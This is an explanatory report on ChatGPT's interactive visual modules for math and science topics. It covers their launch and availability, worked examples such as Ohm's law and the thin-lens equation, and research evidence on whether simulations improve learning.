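# ChatGPT's interactive visual explanations for math and science

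## What did OpenAI launch in March 2026?

On March 10, 2026, OpenAI added interactive visual explanations to its chatbot, ChatGPT, for more than 70 math and science topics. A user who asks about one of these topics can get a written explanation along with an interactive module, a visual in the answer whose variables the user can change. When a value changes, the formula, graph or figure changes with it. Ohm's law, one of the topics, relates voltage to current and resistance (V = IR), so doubling the resistance at a fixed voltage halves the current. A student can look for that pattern by trying different values in the module.

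OpenAI suggested three prompts in its announcement, *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026): "Help me understand the Pythagorean Theorem," "Explain how PV=nRT works" and "How can I find the area of a circle?" The Pythagorean theorem relates the sides of a right triangle (a² + b² = c²). PV = nRT is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure (P), volume (V), amount (n) and temperature (T) using a constant (R). The area of a circle is πr², where r is the radius. None of the prompts includes a request for a picture, because the topic of the question is enough to bring up a module. However, OpenAI wrote only that ChatGPT "can" present one, so an answer on a listed topic may not include it. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now generate interactive visuals to help you with math*, users can change both the equation and its values.

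### The topics

OpenAI listed 25 of the topics alphabetically in an editor's note under the announcement. This report groups them by subject below.

| Subject | Topics that OpenAI named |
|---|---|
| Algebra and trigonometry | binomial square, difference of squares, linear equation, slope–intercept form, trig angle sum identity |
| Geometry | circle area, circle equation, cone surface area, cone volume, cylinder volume, Pythagorean theorem, surface area of a sphere, triangle area |
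| Physics | Coulomb's law, Hooke's law, kinetic energy, lens equation, Ohm's law, period–frequency relation, potential energy |
| Chemistry | Charles' law, PV = nRT |
| Finance | compound interest |
| More than one subject | degrees of freedom, exponential decay |

Some of these topics could be listed under other subjects. Physics courses also cover the gas laws, and exponential decay describes both radioactive atoms and the charge on a discharging capacitor. "Degrees of freedom" is a term in both statistics and mechanics, and OpenAI did not specify which it meant.

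Nearly all the named topics can be expressed as one formula with a few quantities. The surface area of a sphere depends only on its radius, while the lens equation relates the focal length, the distance to the object and the distance to the image. None of the named topics is a proof or comes from biology or calculus. The list ends with "and others," leaving at least 45 topics unnamed. OpenAI described the selection as most relevant to high school and college-age learners, and planned to add subjects over time.

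It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has added more topics since the launch. Its *ChatGPT release notes* announce none through October 30, 2026, but OpenAI could have added some without an entry. By then, it had also begun to take another approach to interactive answers with Intelligent UI, an October 2026 feature in which the model composes an interface for each question.

### Who got it at launch

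OpenAI described the modules' availability in three different ways. In the body of the announcement, it said they were available worldwide, on all plans, from that day. In the editor's note, it described a rollout to all logged-in users, starting the day of the announcement. In the release notes, it narrowed this to logged-in users "across consumer and business plans." ChatGPT works without an account, so the launch did not include students who used it without signing in, and in a rollout some accounts receive a feature before others.

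Most launch-day coverage left out the login condition. Engadget reported that all ChatGPT users had the visuals regardless of subscription, and Kelly, in *OpenAI Adds Interactive Math and Science Learning Tools to ChatGPT* for the trade publication Campus Technology, wrote that they were available on all subscription plans globally. Only The Decoder's *ChatGPT now explains math and physics with interactive visualizations* mentioned the condition. All three articles relied on OpenAI's announcement, so they do not independently confirm who could open a module that day.

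It is unclear whether the launch included ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions. "All plans" would include it, while "consumer and business plans" seems to leave it out. The March 2026 entries in OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* do not mention the modules, although they cover changes as small as a simpler menu for choosing a model. When OpenAI launched an earlier study tool in 2025, Edu customers got it some weeks after everyone else. When it announced interactive quizzes in August 2026, it listed Edu plans by name. This doesn't prove that Edu accounts lacked the modules in March 2026, but a school with an Edu workspace could not have concluded from OpenAI's notices that its students had them.

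### Why OpenAI built the modules

OpenAI's first reason for the launch was demand. It wrote that 140 million people use ChatGPT each week to help them understand math and science concepts. That would be about one in six users, based on the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI had reported eleven days earlier in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at the 140 million figure. It did not say how it distinguished questions about concepts from other questions, whether one such question a week was enough to be counted, or whether the count includes students who paste in a worksheet problem and copy out the solution. The figure is based on OpenAI's classification of what people used ChatGPT for, and does not measure how many of them understood the concept afterward.

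OpenAI was more careful in a later usage report, *Learning Never Stops* (2026), published in August. It noted that its estimates "describe patterns of use, not learning outcomes," and that its analysis of homework messages could not yet establish how often students were practicing productively and how often they wanted a quick answer. The August figures are in different units from the March one, so they can't be used to check it. OpenAI counted more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the peak of the school year, and up to 70 million conversations a week, across all ages, in which people tested themselves. It found an attempt by the learner in only 58% of these self-testing conversations.

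The second reason was that people find math hard. OpenAI cited a recent Gallup survey in which, by its account, a majority of American adults said they struggle with math, and many parents doubted they could help their children with it. The announcement does not name the survey. The most likely match is Gallup's *Math Matters Study* (2025), conducted with Gates Foundation funding. Gallup surveyed 5,136 U.S. adults online from December 2 to 6, 2024, including 808 parents of children in school. It drew them from a panel that it recruits at random, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The margin of error is 1.9 percentage points for all adults and 4.3 for parents.

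If this is the survey, "struggle" is OpenAI's word. Gallup asked, "How does doing math make you feel?" and had respondents select three of ten words: challenged, interested, confused, pressured, excited, happy, angry, tired, bored and afraid. The most popular choices were "challenged," at 60%, and "interested," at 48%. Someone who enjoys a hard puzzle might well pick both. Gallup counted "challenged" as neither positive nor negative, and found that 47% of respondents had only positive feelings about math, 37% had only negative ones and 16% had a mixture. A majority, 53%, therefore had at least one negative feeling, but Gallup counted boredom as negative, and a bored person is not necessarily struggling.

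The part about parents is better supported. Among parents with only positive feelings about math, 73% were confident that they could help with math homework, against 38% of those with only negative feelings. For parents of high schoolers, whose children are among the modules' intended users, Gallup found 60% and 18%. *Math Moves Americans, Mentally and Emotionally*, Senseman's summary for Gallup, also reports that 61% of the positive parents agreed that the homework was clear and easy to understand, against 32% of the negative ones.

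The survey also found that only 32% of adults aged 18 to 24 had exclusively positive feelings about math, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. College-age adults have adopted ChatGPT more than any other age group, according to OpenAI's *Ensuring AI use in education leads to opportunity* (2026). The people most likely to come across a module are therefore among those least likely to enjoy the subject, which is a better argument for the modules than the one OpenAI made.

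### The study tools around the modules

The modules joined a set of tools that OpenAI had been building since the previous summer. In study mode, released on July 29, 2025, ChatGPT leads a student through a problem step by step, with guiding questions and hints instead of a finished answer. *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that it ran on written instructions to the model, which OpenAI had developed with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behavior and mistakes, and its current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. The improvements OpenAI was exploring in 2025 included clearer visualizations, and the modules followed seven months later. Students do not have to switch the modules on, as they do with study mode. The March announcement also mentioned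 quizzes, which are for recall and exam preparation; since August 2026 users can answer interactive ones inside the conversation. In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new interactive quizzes on 5 subjects*, a reviewer who tried them on familiar subjects found them an efficient way to locate gaps. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added flashcards, which ChatGPT makes from a topic or from the student's own notes. The student taps a card to flip it, then marks the answer as known or as one to practice again.

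### How researchers test a claim about learning

OpenAI linked the modules to research suggesting that interactive visuals can give many students a stronger conceptual understanding than traditional instruction. Conceptual understanding means knowing how quantities relate and why, rather than just how to carry out a procedure. For example, a student may calculate a cylinder's volume correctly without realizing that doubling the radius quadruples the volume. The announcement includes favorable comments about the modules from early testers and a teacher, but no test scores.

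To show that a tool improves learning, researchers need to compare students who use it with similar students who learn the same material without it. OpenAI's August report, for example, describes Casey Cuny, a California English teacher who used a ChatGPT writing exercise twice a week for two weeks. Cuny's students then scored 23% above the school average on a district writing assessment, but OpenAI noted that this comparison does not establish that AI caused the result. The students may have been better writers to begin with, and the skill of their teacher, who was California's Teacher of the Year for 2024, may also have contributed.

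A randomized trial deals with this problem. Researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large enough and one does clearly better, the researchers can attribute the difference to the condition. Students with a module may well do better than students who got nothing, but that would not show whether the moving visual or the written explanation beside it had helped. To find out, researchers would need to give the comparison group the same explanation with a still picture.

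The timing of a test also affects what it measures. A test taken with the tool open shows what students can do with its help, and one taken a minute later may capture little more than short-term memory. A delayed test comes days or weeks later, and for a study tool, students should take it unaided. The two kinds of result can conflict. In a randomized study in Turkey that OpenAI described, high school students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. Six days before OpenAI launched the modules, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported on the company's new framework for tracking learning over time and quoted the company's view that what matters is whether the gains last.

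Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose 50 students learn about cylinders with a module and 50 with a still picture. On a test a week later, the module group averages 74 points and the other group 70, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. The effect size is then (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the module group did better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the module made no difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same four-point lead would give an effect size of only 0.2.

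Dividing by the spread makes it easier to compare tests with different scales, but it doesn't account for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. With 50 students in each group and a standard deviation of 10, the interval for the four-point lead runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the module may have had almost no effect. With 200 students in each group, it would run from about 2 to 6.

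## How does an interactive module work?

A student types a question, gets a figure that responds to changes, and may then ask another question. OpenAI's descriptions and one reviewer's test cover most of what the student sees but not what happens inside ChatGPT, so part of the account below is inference.

### One use from start to finish

A student who has forgotten how the Pythagorean theorem works can ask ChatGPT for help, and the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. OpenAI's sample question about the area of a circle begins with "How can I" in the announcement and "How do I" in the release notes. The technology site TechBriefly gives the example "What is a lens equation?"

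ChatGPT then has to recognize that the question is about a supported topic. This step is inferred from the fact that certain topics can bring up a module. OpenAI did not explain how questions are matched to topics. The language model might pick a module in the same way that it decides to search the web, or a separate program might sort the questions first. It is also unclear how well the matching works when a student doesn't name the topic. For example, "How long a ladder do I need to reach a window 4 meters up if its foot is 3 meters from the wall?" is a Pythagorean problem, but the student may not realize that the theorem applies. OpenAI's sample questions all include the topic's name, so they don't show whether a question like this would bring up the module. A student who wants the module should probably name the topic.

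TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new visual explanations for math* describes the next two steps, in which ChatGPT answers and the user changes a value. The reviewer asked for help with the Pythagorean theorem and got a written explanation beside a right triangle. Sliders set the lengths of the two shorter sides, or legs, and the longest side, the hypotenuse, adjusted automatically. A square drawn on each side of the triangle changed size with that side.

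The controls varied by module. When the reviewer asked about the distance between two points on a graph, the module let users drag the points around a grid. It drew a line between them and showed the calculated distance beside the diagram. A probability module had a control for the chances of two events. OpenAI also wrote that users can "manipulate formulas," but the reviewer did not describe doing so. The phrase could mean rearranging V = IR to find the current, changing a number in the equation of a line, or moving the sliders.

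The module recalculates when the student changes a value. Both OpenAI and TechRadar describe the effect as instant, which suggests that ordinary program code in the student's browser or app does the calculation. If each slider movement sent a request to the language model, the student would have to wait for a reply, and the triangle would not stretch smoothly. This is also an inference, but a fairly safe one. If it is correct, the module is a small simulation, a program that computes how a system behaves from values the learner sets.

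Finally, the student can type a follow-up question. Anjini Grover, a high school math teacher quoted in OpenAI's announcement, liked that the feature "actively prompts you to extend thinking" after the original question. Grover gave no example of such a prompt and did not say whether it appeared in the module or in the text.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT receives the values a student has set. If it doesn't, it can't determine which change the student means by "Why did it only grow that much?" The student can avoid the problem by including the numbers: "I changed one leg from 3 to 6 and left the other at 4. Why didn't the hypotenuse double?"

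### Did OpenAI build the modules in advance?

OpenAI did not say whether its staff had built the March modules in advance or whether the language model wrote each one when a student asked. Engadget reported that ChatGPT "will generate dynamic visuals," and TechRadar wrote that it "now generates interactive diagrams," but neither reported examining the code, and a reporter might also use "generate" for a chatbot that displays a ready-made diagram.

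The best evidence that the modules were ready-made is that the feature was limited to a list of topics. A model that can write an interactive triangle on request can probably also write an interactive parabola, so a list would be unnecessary. A team building modules one at a time would have a list and extend it gradually, as OpenAI said it planned to. However, OpenAI might have let the model write the modules but limited the feature to topics on which the results had been tested.

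The probability module is a smaller clue. TechRadar's reviewer asked how independent events work, using two coin flips as an example. Two events are independent if one doesn't affect the chance of the other, so the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. The module let the user change the probabilities of the two events and displayed four regions, presumably one for each combination of outcomes. With fair coins, each region is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the reviewer found all four equal. But someone designing a module about fair coins would have little reason to let the user change the probabilities. It looks more like a general module on independent events that ChatGPT showed because it matched the question.

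A middle possibility is that people build a template and the model fills in labels, starting values or an example. That would fit *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*, in which OpenAI executive Fidji Simo described ChatGPT as a whole moving toward a "fully generative UI that brings in the right components." "Generative" suggests that the model composes the interface, and "components" suggests that it uses existing parts to do so. The post doesn't mention the math modules, though, so it is only background.

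By August 2026, ChatGPT was creating some interactive content during the conversation. On August 21, OpenAI announced that such content could now begin appearing on the web "while it is still being created." OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement whether this included the math and science modules, and how they worked could have changed between March and August.

Ready-made modules or templates therefore seem somewhat more likely for March. One could test this by asking the same question from several accounts and comparing the sliders, their ranges and their labels. Large differences would suggest that the model was writing the modules. Another test would be to ask about a triangle with legs of 7 and 24. If the module opened with those values, at least some of its content would have to come from the question.

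### Ohm's law: what the module holds fixed

Most of the modules are based on a formula that links several quantities, where the values of all but one determine the last. The student sets one or more of the quantities, the module computes another, and any others stay fixed. For example, Ohm's law, V = IR, links three quantities, and the ideal gas law links four, along with a constant.

Someone has to decide which quantity goes in which role, and that decision affects what the student learns. In a circuit with 12 volts across a 4-ohm resistor, the current is 12 / 4 = 3 amperes. The power, which is the rate at which the resistor turns electrical energy into heat, is voltage times current, or 12 × 3 = 36 watts. The table shows what happens to the circuit, including its power, when one quantity doubles and another stays fixed.

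| Held fixed | Doubled | Computed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 12 volts | Resistance, to 8 ohms | Current falls to 1.5 amperes | Falls to 18 watts |
| Current, 3 amperes | Resistance, to 8 ohms | Voltage rises to 24 volts | Rises to 72 watts |
| Resistance, 4 ohms | Voltage, to 24 volts | Current rises to 6 amperes | Rises to 144 watts |

A larger resistance produces less heat at a fixed voltage but more heat at a fixed current. A car battery keeps its voltage roughly constant, while the power supply for an LED lamp often keeps the current constant. A student who used a module with a fixed voltage and only a resistance slider would always see heat fall as resistance rises, and might take that for a general rule.

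A module could also hold the current fixed and compute the resistance from the voltage. Doubling the voltage would then correctly double the computed resistance, but a student could easily conclude that turning up the voltage increases a resistor's resistance. In an ordinary resistor, the current rises instead. To keep the current at 3 amperes when the voltage doubles, someone would have to swap the resistor for one with twice the resistance. V = IR holds whichever quantity one solves for, but a slider makes one quantity look like the cause and another like the effect.

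Movement is most useful here for showing the shape of the relationship between resistance and current. A student who reads that doubling the resistance halves the current may not realize how uneven the changes are. At 12 volts, going from 1 ohm to 2 ohms cuts the current from 12 amperes to 6, while going from 8 ohms to 9 cuts it only from 1.5 to about 1.33. Someone who drags a slider to raise the resistance at a steady speed sees the current drop steeply and then level off. A printed graph shows the same curve, but the student has to know how to read it.

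Ohm's law describes only materials whose resistance stays the same when the voltage changes. The tungsten filament in an incandescent bulb gets hotter as the current rises, which increases its resistance, so doubling the voltage less than doubles the current. A silicon diode lets very little current through until the voltage reaches roughly 0.6 or 0.7 volts, and then the current climbs steeply. Dividing voltage by current still gives the resistance at that point, but that value no longer predicts the current at another voltage. A module that always computes I = V/R would never show these effects, even if it pictured a light bulb.

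The formula also breaks down at the low end of the slider, where the computed current grows without limit as the resistance approaches zero. A real battery has internal resistance, which limits the current. If that resistance is 0.1 ohms, a 12-volt battery can deliver at most 120 amperes.

These numbers and those in the examples that follow come from the formulas, not from ChatGPT's screen. OpenAI's announcement gives no slider ranges or starting values.

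### The right triangle

For a right triangle with legs a and b, the hypotenuse is c = √(a² + b²). Legs of 3 and 4 give √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5. Doubling the first leg to 6 while the second stays at 4 increases the hypotenuse by only 44%, to √(36 + 16) = √52, or about 7.21. Doubling both legs, to 6 and 8, doubles the hypotenuse to 10.

A moving triangle makes it easy to notice that changing one leg can affect the hypotenuse more than changing the other. With legs of 40 and 4, the hypotenuse is about 40.2. Lengthening the short leg from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.1, while lengthening the long one from 40 to 41 adds almost 1. The squares on the sides help explain the difference, since the short leg's square grows from 16 to 25, a small addition to the long leg's 1,600. A textbook could list these numbers, but a student would be less likely to discover them by accident.

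In the ladder problem, the hypotenuse stays fixed, so a slider would move one leg and the formula would determine the other. A 5-meter ladder with its foot 3 meters from the wall reaches 4 meters up. If the foot slides out to 4 meters, the top drops to 3 meters. If the foot slides another 90 centimeters, the top drops about 2 more meters, to about 1 meter above the ground. The sliders that TechRadar described set both legs, so they don't directly reproduce this, although a student could adjust both to keep the hypotenuse at 5 meters.

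Students can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. In the distance module, which uses the same theorem, TechRadar's reviewer noticed that the distance grew rapidly when a point moved diagonally and more slowly when it moved horizontally or vertically. This is true for some positions, but partly because the diagonal move is longer. For example, if one point is 3 units to the right of another and 4 units above it, they are 5 units apart. Moving the first point one unit right adds about 0.66 to the distance, and moving it one unit up adds 0.83. Moving it one unit in both directions adds 1.40, but the point travels about 1.41 units.

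The rest depends on where the points are. If they are level with each other and 5 units apart, moving one point a unit directly away from the other adds a full unit to the distance, while a diagonal move of the same length adds only about 0.75. The actual rule is that the distance grows fastest when one point moves straight away from the other. To find this rule, a student would have to try several starting positions or ask why the diagonal seemed special.

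The module also can't prove the theorem, because a student can try only some of the infinitely many possible triangles. More importantly, a module that calculates the hypotenuse with c = √(a² + b²) uses the theorem to produce its numbers, so they will always agree with it. If the drawing is to scale, measuring the longest side on the screen with a ruler would be a better check, but it would confirm the theorem only for the triangles measured, and only as precisely as the ruler allows.

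A proof of the Pythagorean theorem has to work for every right triangle. One common proof arranges four copies of a triangle with legs a and b and hypotenuse c inside a square with sides of length a + b, leaving a tilted square of side c in the middle. The large square's area is (a + b)², or a² + 2ab + b². The four triangles have a combined area of 4 × ab/2 = 2ab, so the tilted square has an area of a² + b². Its area is also c², so a² + b² = c². With legs of 3 and 4, the large square has an area of 49, the triangles 24 and the tilted square 25. Animation could make the arrangement easier to follow, but the algebra proves the theorem because it doesn't depend on the lengths chosen.

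Students also can't find out why the triangle must have a right angle if they can change only the legs. When two sides are 3 and 4, the third side is √13 (about 3.61) if the angle between them is 60 degrees, and √37 (about 6.08) if it is 120 degrees. A slider for the angle would show that the theorem's result of 5 holds only at 90 degrees.

### The ideal gas law

In PV = nRT, the constant R is 8.314 when pressure is in kilopascals, volume in liters, amount in moles (a standard number of molecules) and temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. One mole of gas at 273 K, the freezing point of water, in 22.4 liters has a pressure of 1 × 8.314 × 273 / 22.4, or about 101 kilopascals, which is roughly normal air pressure. Halving the volume to 11.2 liters at the same amount and temperature doubles the pressure to about 203 kilopascals.

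Heating the gas to 546 K while the volume stays at the original 22.4 liters, as it would in a rigid, sealed can, also gives about 203 kilopascals. In a cylinder with a freely moving piston, the pressure stays fixed instead, and the same heating doubles the volume to 44.8 liters. This relationship is Charles' law, which OpenAI lists as a separate topic. Students often learn the gas laws as separate formulas. A module that let them choose what stays fixed could show that these laws are all cases of one formula, which is harder to convey in a list of equations.

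The temperature slider's units also matter. At a fixed volume, doubling the temperature in kelvins doubles the pressure, but going from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius raises it by only about 7%, because the gas has gone from 293 K to 313 K. A student using a Celsius slider would see the pressure rise in a straight line and might still miss that it is proportional to the temperature above absolute zero.

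The formula also doesn't include time. A student who drags the volume slider quickly gets the same pressure as one who drags it slowly, but a real gas heats up when it is compressed quickly, as in a bicycle pump. If a gas like air starts at 273 K and shrinks to half its volume before any heat can escape, it reaches about 360 K. Its pressure is then around 267 kilopascals, rather than the 203 it would be at a fixed temperature. The formula still applies, but a module that holds the temperature fixed is accurate only when the compression is slow enough for the heat to leave.

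The formula PV = nRT becomes inaccurate at high pressure. It assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. This works well for air in a room, where the molecules are far apart. In a small enough volume, their size and attraction matter, and the gas may become a liquid. Carbon dioxide at 273 K begins to liquefy at about 35 times normal air pressure. On a slider based on the formula, the computed pressure would keep rising smoothly past that point, with no sign that the gas had begun to liquefy.

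### The thin lens

The thin lens equation is 1/f = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where f is the focal length and d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the lens to the object and to the image. The focal length is the distance at which the lens focuses light from a faraway object. If a converging lens, such as a simple magnifying glass, has a focal length of 10 centimeters and the object is 30 centimeters away, then 1/d₂ = 1/10 − 1/30 = 1/15, so the image is 15 centimeters from the lens. The ratio of the image's size to the object's size is d₂/d₁.

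| Object's distance | Image's distance | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 15 cm, on the far side of the lens | Upside down, half the object's size |
| 20 cm | 20 cm, on the far side of the lens | Upside down, same size as the object |
| 10 cm | None | Light from each point leaves the lens in parallel rays, which never meet |
| 5 cm | 10 cm, on the object's side of the lens | Virtual, upright, twice the object's size |

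For the object at 5 centimeters, the equation gives 1/d₂ = 1/10 − 1/5 = −1/10, so d₂ is −10. The minus sign means the image is on the same side of the lens as the object. It is a virtual image, which means the light only appears to come from there. Someone looking through the lens can see it, but it won't appear on a piece of paper held at that spot.

Of the four examples, this one probably gains the most from movement, because the important changes happen between the rows of the table. As the object moves in from 20 centimeters, the image moves away faster and faster. It is at 30 centimeters when the object is at 15, 60 when the object is at 12, and 110 when the object is at 11. With the object at 10.1 centimeters, the image is more than 10 meters away. At 9.9 centimeters, the image is nearly 10 meters away on the other side of the lens, and it comes closer as the object continues inward.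 A student with only the table would see three separate kinds of result and might have to memorize them, while dragging the object through the focal point shows how they are connected.

At exactly 10 centimeters, the module has to handle a division by zero, because 1/d₂ is 0. It could omit the image, display an infinity sign or draw the parallel rays. The rays would be the most informative, since they show why there is no image. A slider that moves in large steps might skip this position.

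The lens also shows what happens when a different quantity is fixed. In many cameras, the focal length stays the same while the photographer focuses, and the lens moves to put the image on the sensor. In the eye, the distance from the lens to the retina hardly changes, so the focal length has to change instead. A rough model of the eye is a thin lens 2 centimeters in front of the retina. It needs a focal length of 2 centimeters to focus on a distant mountain, and about 1.85 centimeters to focus on a book 25 centimeters away. The equation is the same as in the magnifying glass example, but here it is solved for the focal length.

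The equation also assumes that the lens is thin enough for both distances to be measured from the same point. It works best for light that passes near the center of the lens at a small angle, and it ignores the slight differences in how glass bends different colors. For a thick lens, the starting point for each distance has to be specified. A glass ball 4 centimeters across, for example, focuses light from a distant object about 3 centimeters from its center, or about 1 centimeter from its surface. A student who used 1 centimeter as the focal length in the thin-lens equation would get the wrong answer for nearby objects.

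## Does changing variables in a visual help people learn?

OpenAI linked to a study to support its claim that interactive visuals can work better than traditional instruction for many students. It did not name the study in the announcement or describe its participants, its test or the size of its result. It also did not define "traditional instruction," which could mean a lecture, a textbook chapter or a lab session with real equipment, and a simulation might easily work better than one of these but not another.

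Research on similar tools mostly supports the modest claim that changing variables in a visual helps people learn. On average, students who used simulations or movable graphs in class scored higher than students who didn't. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because many of the studies were small and researchers rarely assigned students to groups at random. Most of the evidence also comes from schools, where students had a teacher and a planned lesson, and a student using ChatGPT may have neither.

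### Why it might help, and why it might not

*The potential of digital tools to enhance mathematics and science learning* (Hillmayr, Ziernwald and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways a learner can interact with a digital tool: asking for information or getting feedback on an answer, controlling the pace and order of the material, and manipulating what is on the screen. In ChatGPT's modules, learners mainly manipulate what is on the screen, and they can ask questions and get feedback in the surrounding chat.

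Changing a variable in a visual lets students test a belief quickly. A student who thinks that doubling one leg of a right triangle doubles the hypotenuse can discover the mistake in a couple of seconds, while the same mistake in a notebook may go unnoticed until a teacher marks it. This works only if the student has a belief to test before moving the slider.

It may also help that two representations, such as an equation and its graph, change together. In the equation y = mx + b, m is the slope of a line. A student who increases m and watches the line get steeper can connect the symbol with the picture. With pencil and paper, the student would have to draw several lines and compare them, and might end up thinking more about the drawing than about the slope.

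However, a moving visual can give a student too much to attend to. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, has room for only a few new items, and psychologists call the demand on it cognitive load. A student who drags an object toward a lens for the first time may have to follow the image's position, its size, whether it is upside down, two changing distances and a written explanation. An experienced student knows to watch what happens near the focal point, but a beginner may watch the wrong thing or try to watch everything.

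The text beside the figure may make this worse. The psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, which Hillmayr and colleagues use, assumes that people process what they see and what they hear in separate channels, each with limited capacity. Students can watch a figure move while a teacher talks, but they have to stop watching to read a written explanation.

It is unclear how much cognitive load matters in practice. El Tegani and Wegner (2025), in *Simulations in Science Education*, reviewed 42 texts and found that simulations increased students' knowledge and confidence in their own abilities, but could draw no clear conclusion about cognitive load or interest. *LivePhys* (2026) randomly assigned 20 undergraduates to work on the same physics problems for the same length of time, with either a textbook or generated simulations. The simulation group reported much less mental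 demand, with an effect size of 1.52, as well as less effort and frustration. With only ten students in each group, the true effect on mental demand could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5. These results are students' ratings of how hard the work felt, not test scores. Work may feel easier because a simulation makes the physics clearer, or because it does some of the thinking for the student.

Students can also move sliders a lot without learning much. A student who changes the voltage and the resistance at the same time can't tell which one affected the current. Another may drag each slider from end to end and notice only that some numbers rise and others fall.

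Perhaps the hardest problem to notice is that a student's sense of understanding may last only while the visual is on screen. A student may find it obvious that the hypotenuse gets longer as a leg grows, but be unable to calculate its new length on paper. OpenAI's early testers said the modules helped them understand how variables relate to one another. They may have been right, but a student who only felt they understood would say the same thing.

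### Evidence from PhET, GeoGebra and Desmos

Teachers were using adjustable visuals long before ChatGPT offered them. PhET, a project at the University of Colorado, makes simulations of topics such as electric circuits and waves. More than 50 million learners ran its simulations more than 250 million times in 2025 (PhET, 2025). In GeoGebra, math software for constructing figures and graphs, a student can drag one corner of a triangle and everything that depends on that corner moves too. In Desmos, an online graphing calculator, a student can type y = mx + b and get sliders for m and b, which is very similar to using a ChatGPT module on linear equations.

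Researchers have combined many studies of such tools in meta-analyses, which calculate an average effect size. Hillmayr and colleagues covered digital tools of all kinds in secondary school math and science. Fadillah, Alawyah and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of PhET Simulations in Physics Education*, looked only at PhET. *Gender imbalance in instructional dynamic versus static visualizations* covers the narrower question of whether moving visuals teach better than still ones.

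| Meta-analysis | What students used | Comparison | Studies | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillmayr and colleagues | Digital tools of all kinds | Teaching without digital tools | 92 | 0.65 |
| Same | Simulations, such as virtual labs | Same | 36 | 0.63 |
| Same | Dynamic math tools, such as GeoGebra | Same | 6 | 1.02 |
| Fadillah and colleagues | PhET simulations | Teaching without PhET | 20 | 0.83 |
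| *Gender imbalance in instructional dynamic versus static visualizations* | Moving visuals | Still visuals | 46 | 0.23 |

Hillmayr and colleagues' average of 0.65 is probably too high because of publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found a clear benefit than one that found nothing. This particularly affects small studies, which are easier to leave unpublished. Hillmayr and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is a typical sign of this bias. They then used a method that estimates how many unfavorable results are missing and adds them back in. It added 28 studies and reduced the average to 0.35. With an effect of 0.65, the average student with a digital tool would do better than about 74% of the comparison group, compared with about 64% for an effect of 0.35.

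The largest studies found smaller effects on average, which is another reason for caution. The average effect was 0.72 in the 59 studies with 100 students or fewer, but 0.28 (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.68) in the five with more than 500. However, one large study, a 2010 math study by Roschelle and colleagues, found an effect of 0.59, the most precise result in the collection. Teachers in that study had training in the software and used it alongside their other methods.

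Researchers randomly assigned students to groups in only five of the 92 studies. Most of the others compared existing classes, which may have differed from the start. Novelty could also explain part of the benefit, since students may well try harder when a lesson is unusual. Studies that lasted one day had an average effect of 0.86, compared with 0.46 for those that lasted more than six months, but there were only five studies of each kind and the difference could be due to chance.

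The average effect of 1.02 for dynamic math tools comes from only six studies, but it looks like the most encouraging result for ChatGPT's modules, since many of them do much the same thing. The most precise of the six, published by Hegedus and colleagues in 2015, found a much smaller effect of 0.35. Its standard error, which indicates roughly how far chance could have shifted the result, was 0.07, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 for the other five. Hillmayr and colleagues gave the six studies fairly similar weight. Weighting them by precision alone would reduce the average to about 0.51. Three of the six, with effects between 1.08 and 1.84, tested GeoGebra.

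A later review, *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of Dynamic mathematics Software* (2024), included 68 studies of students from kindergarten through high school and found an average effect of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02). This makes it less likely that the benefit found in six studies was due to chance. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, because adding more small studies with the same bias would make the average more precise but not more accurate. Hillmayr and colleagues do not give a separate result for Desmos. It probably works about as well as GeoGebra for graphs, but that is a guess based on their similarity.

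### What the PhET average hides

Fadillah and colleagues' average of 0.83 for PhET has a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.06. They found 20 qualifying articles from 2018 to 2023, with 47 separate results for 4,563 students. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is of little use for predicting the result in a particular class.

Fadillah and colleagues checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. They judged the plot roughly symmetrical and concluded that bias was unlikely to have affected their findings. This is weaker evidence than a correction like the one Hillmayr and colleagues made, because people can disagree about what looks symmetrical. Fadillah and colleagues also treated the 47 results as independent, even though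 two articles supplied eight each. If several results came from the same students, the confidence interval should be wider.

The comparison between classroom and online use seems especially relevant to ChatGPT. The average effect was 1.08 when students used PhET in face-to-face classes and 0.27 when they used it online. Fadillah and colleagues suggest that students in a classroom benefit from immediate help and group work, which is plausible. But the 13 online results came from three articles, and only three of those results were for achievement. The other ten were for attitudes or the practical skills of doing science. A few lessons might raise students' test scores without making them like physics more, so the comparison doesn't show that PhET teaches less online.

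The same problem affects the comparison by age. PhET had an average effect of 1.00 in senior high school but only 0.18 in junior high school. Fadillah and colleagues suggest that younger students may be less ready for abstract ideas, but eight of the 11 junior high results measured attitudes toward physics. The average for electrostatics, 3.26, is hard to believe, because it would mean that the average PhET student did better than 99.9% of the comparison group. It comes from three results, two of which measured motivation.

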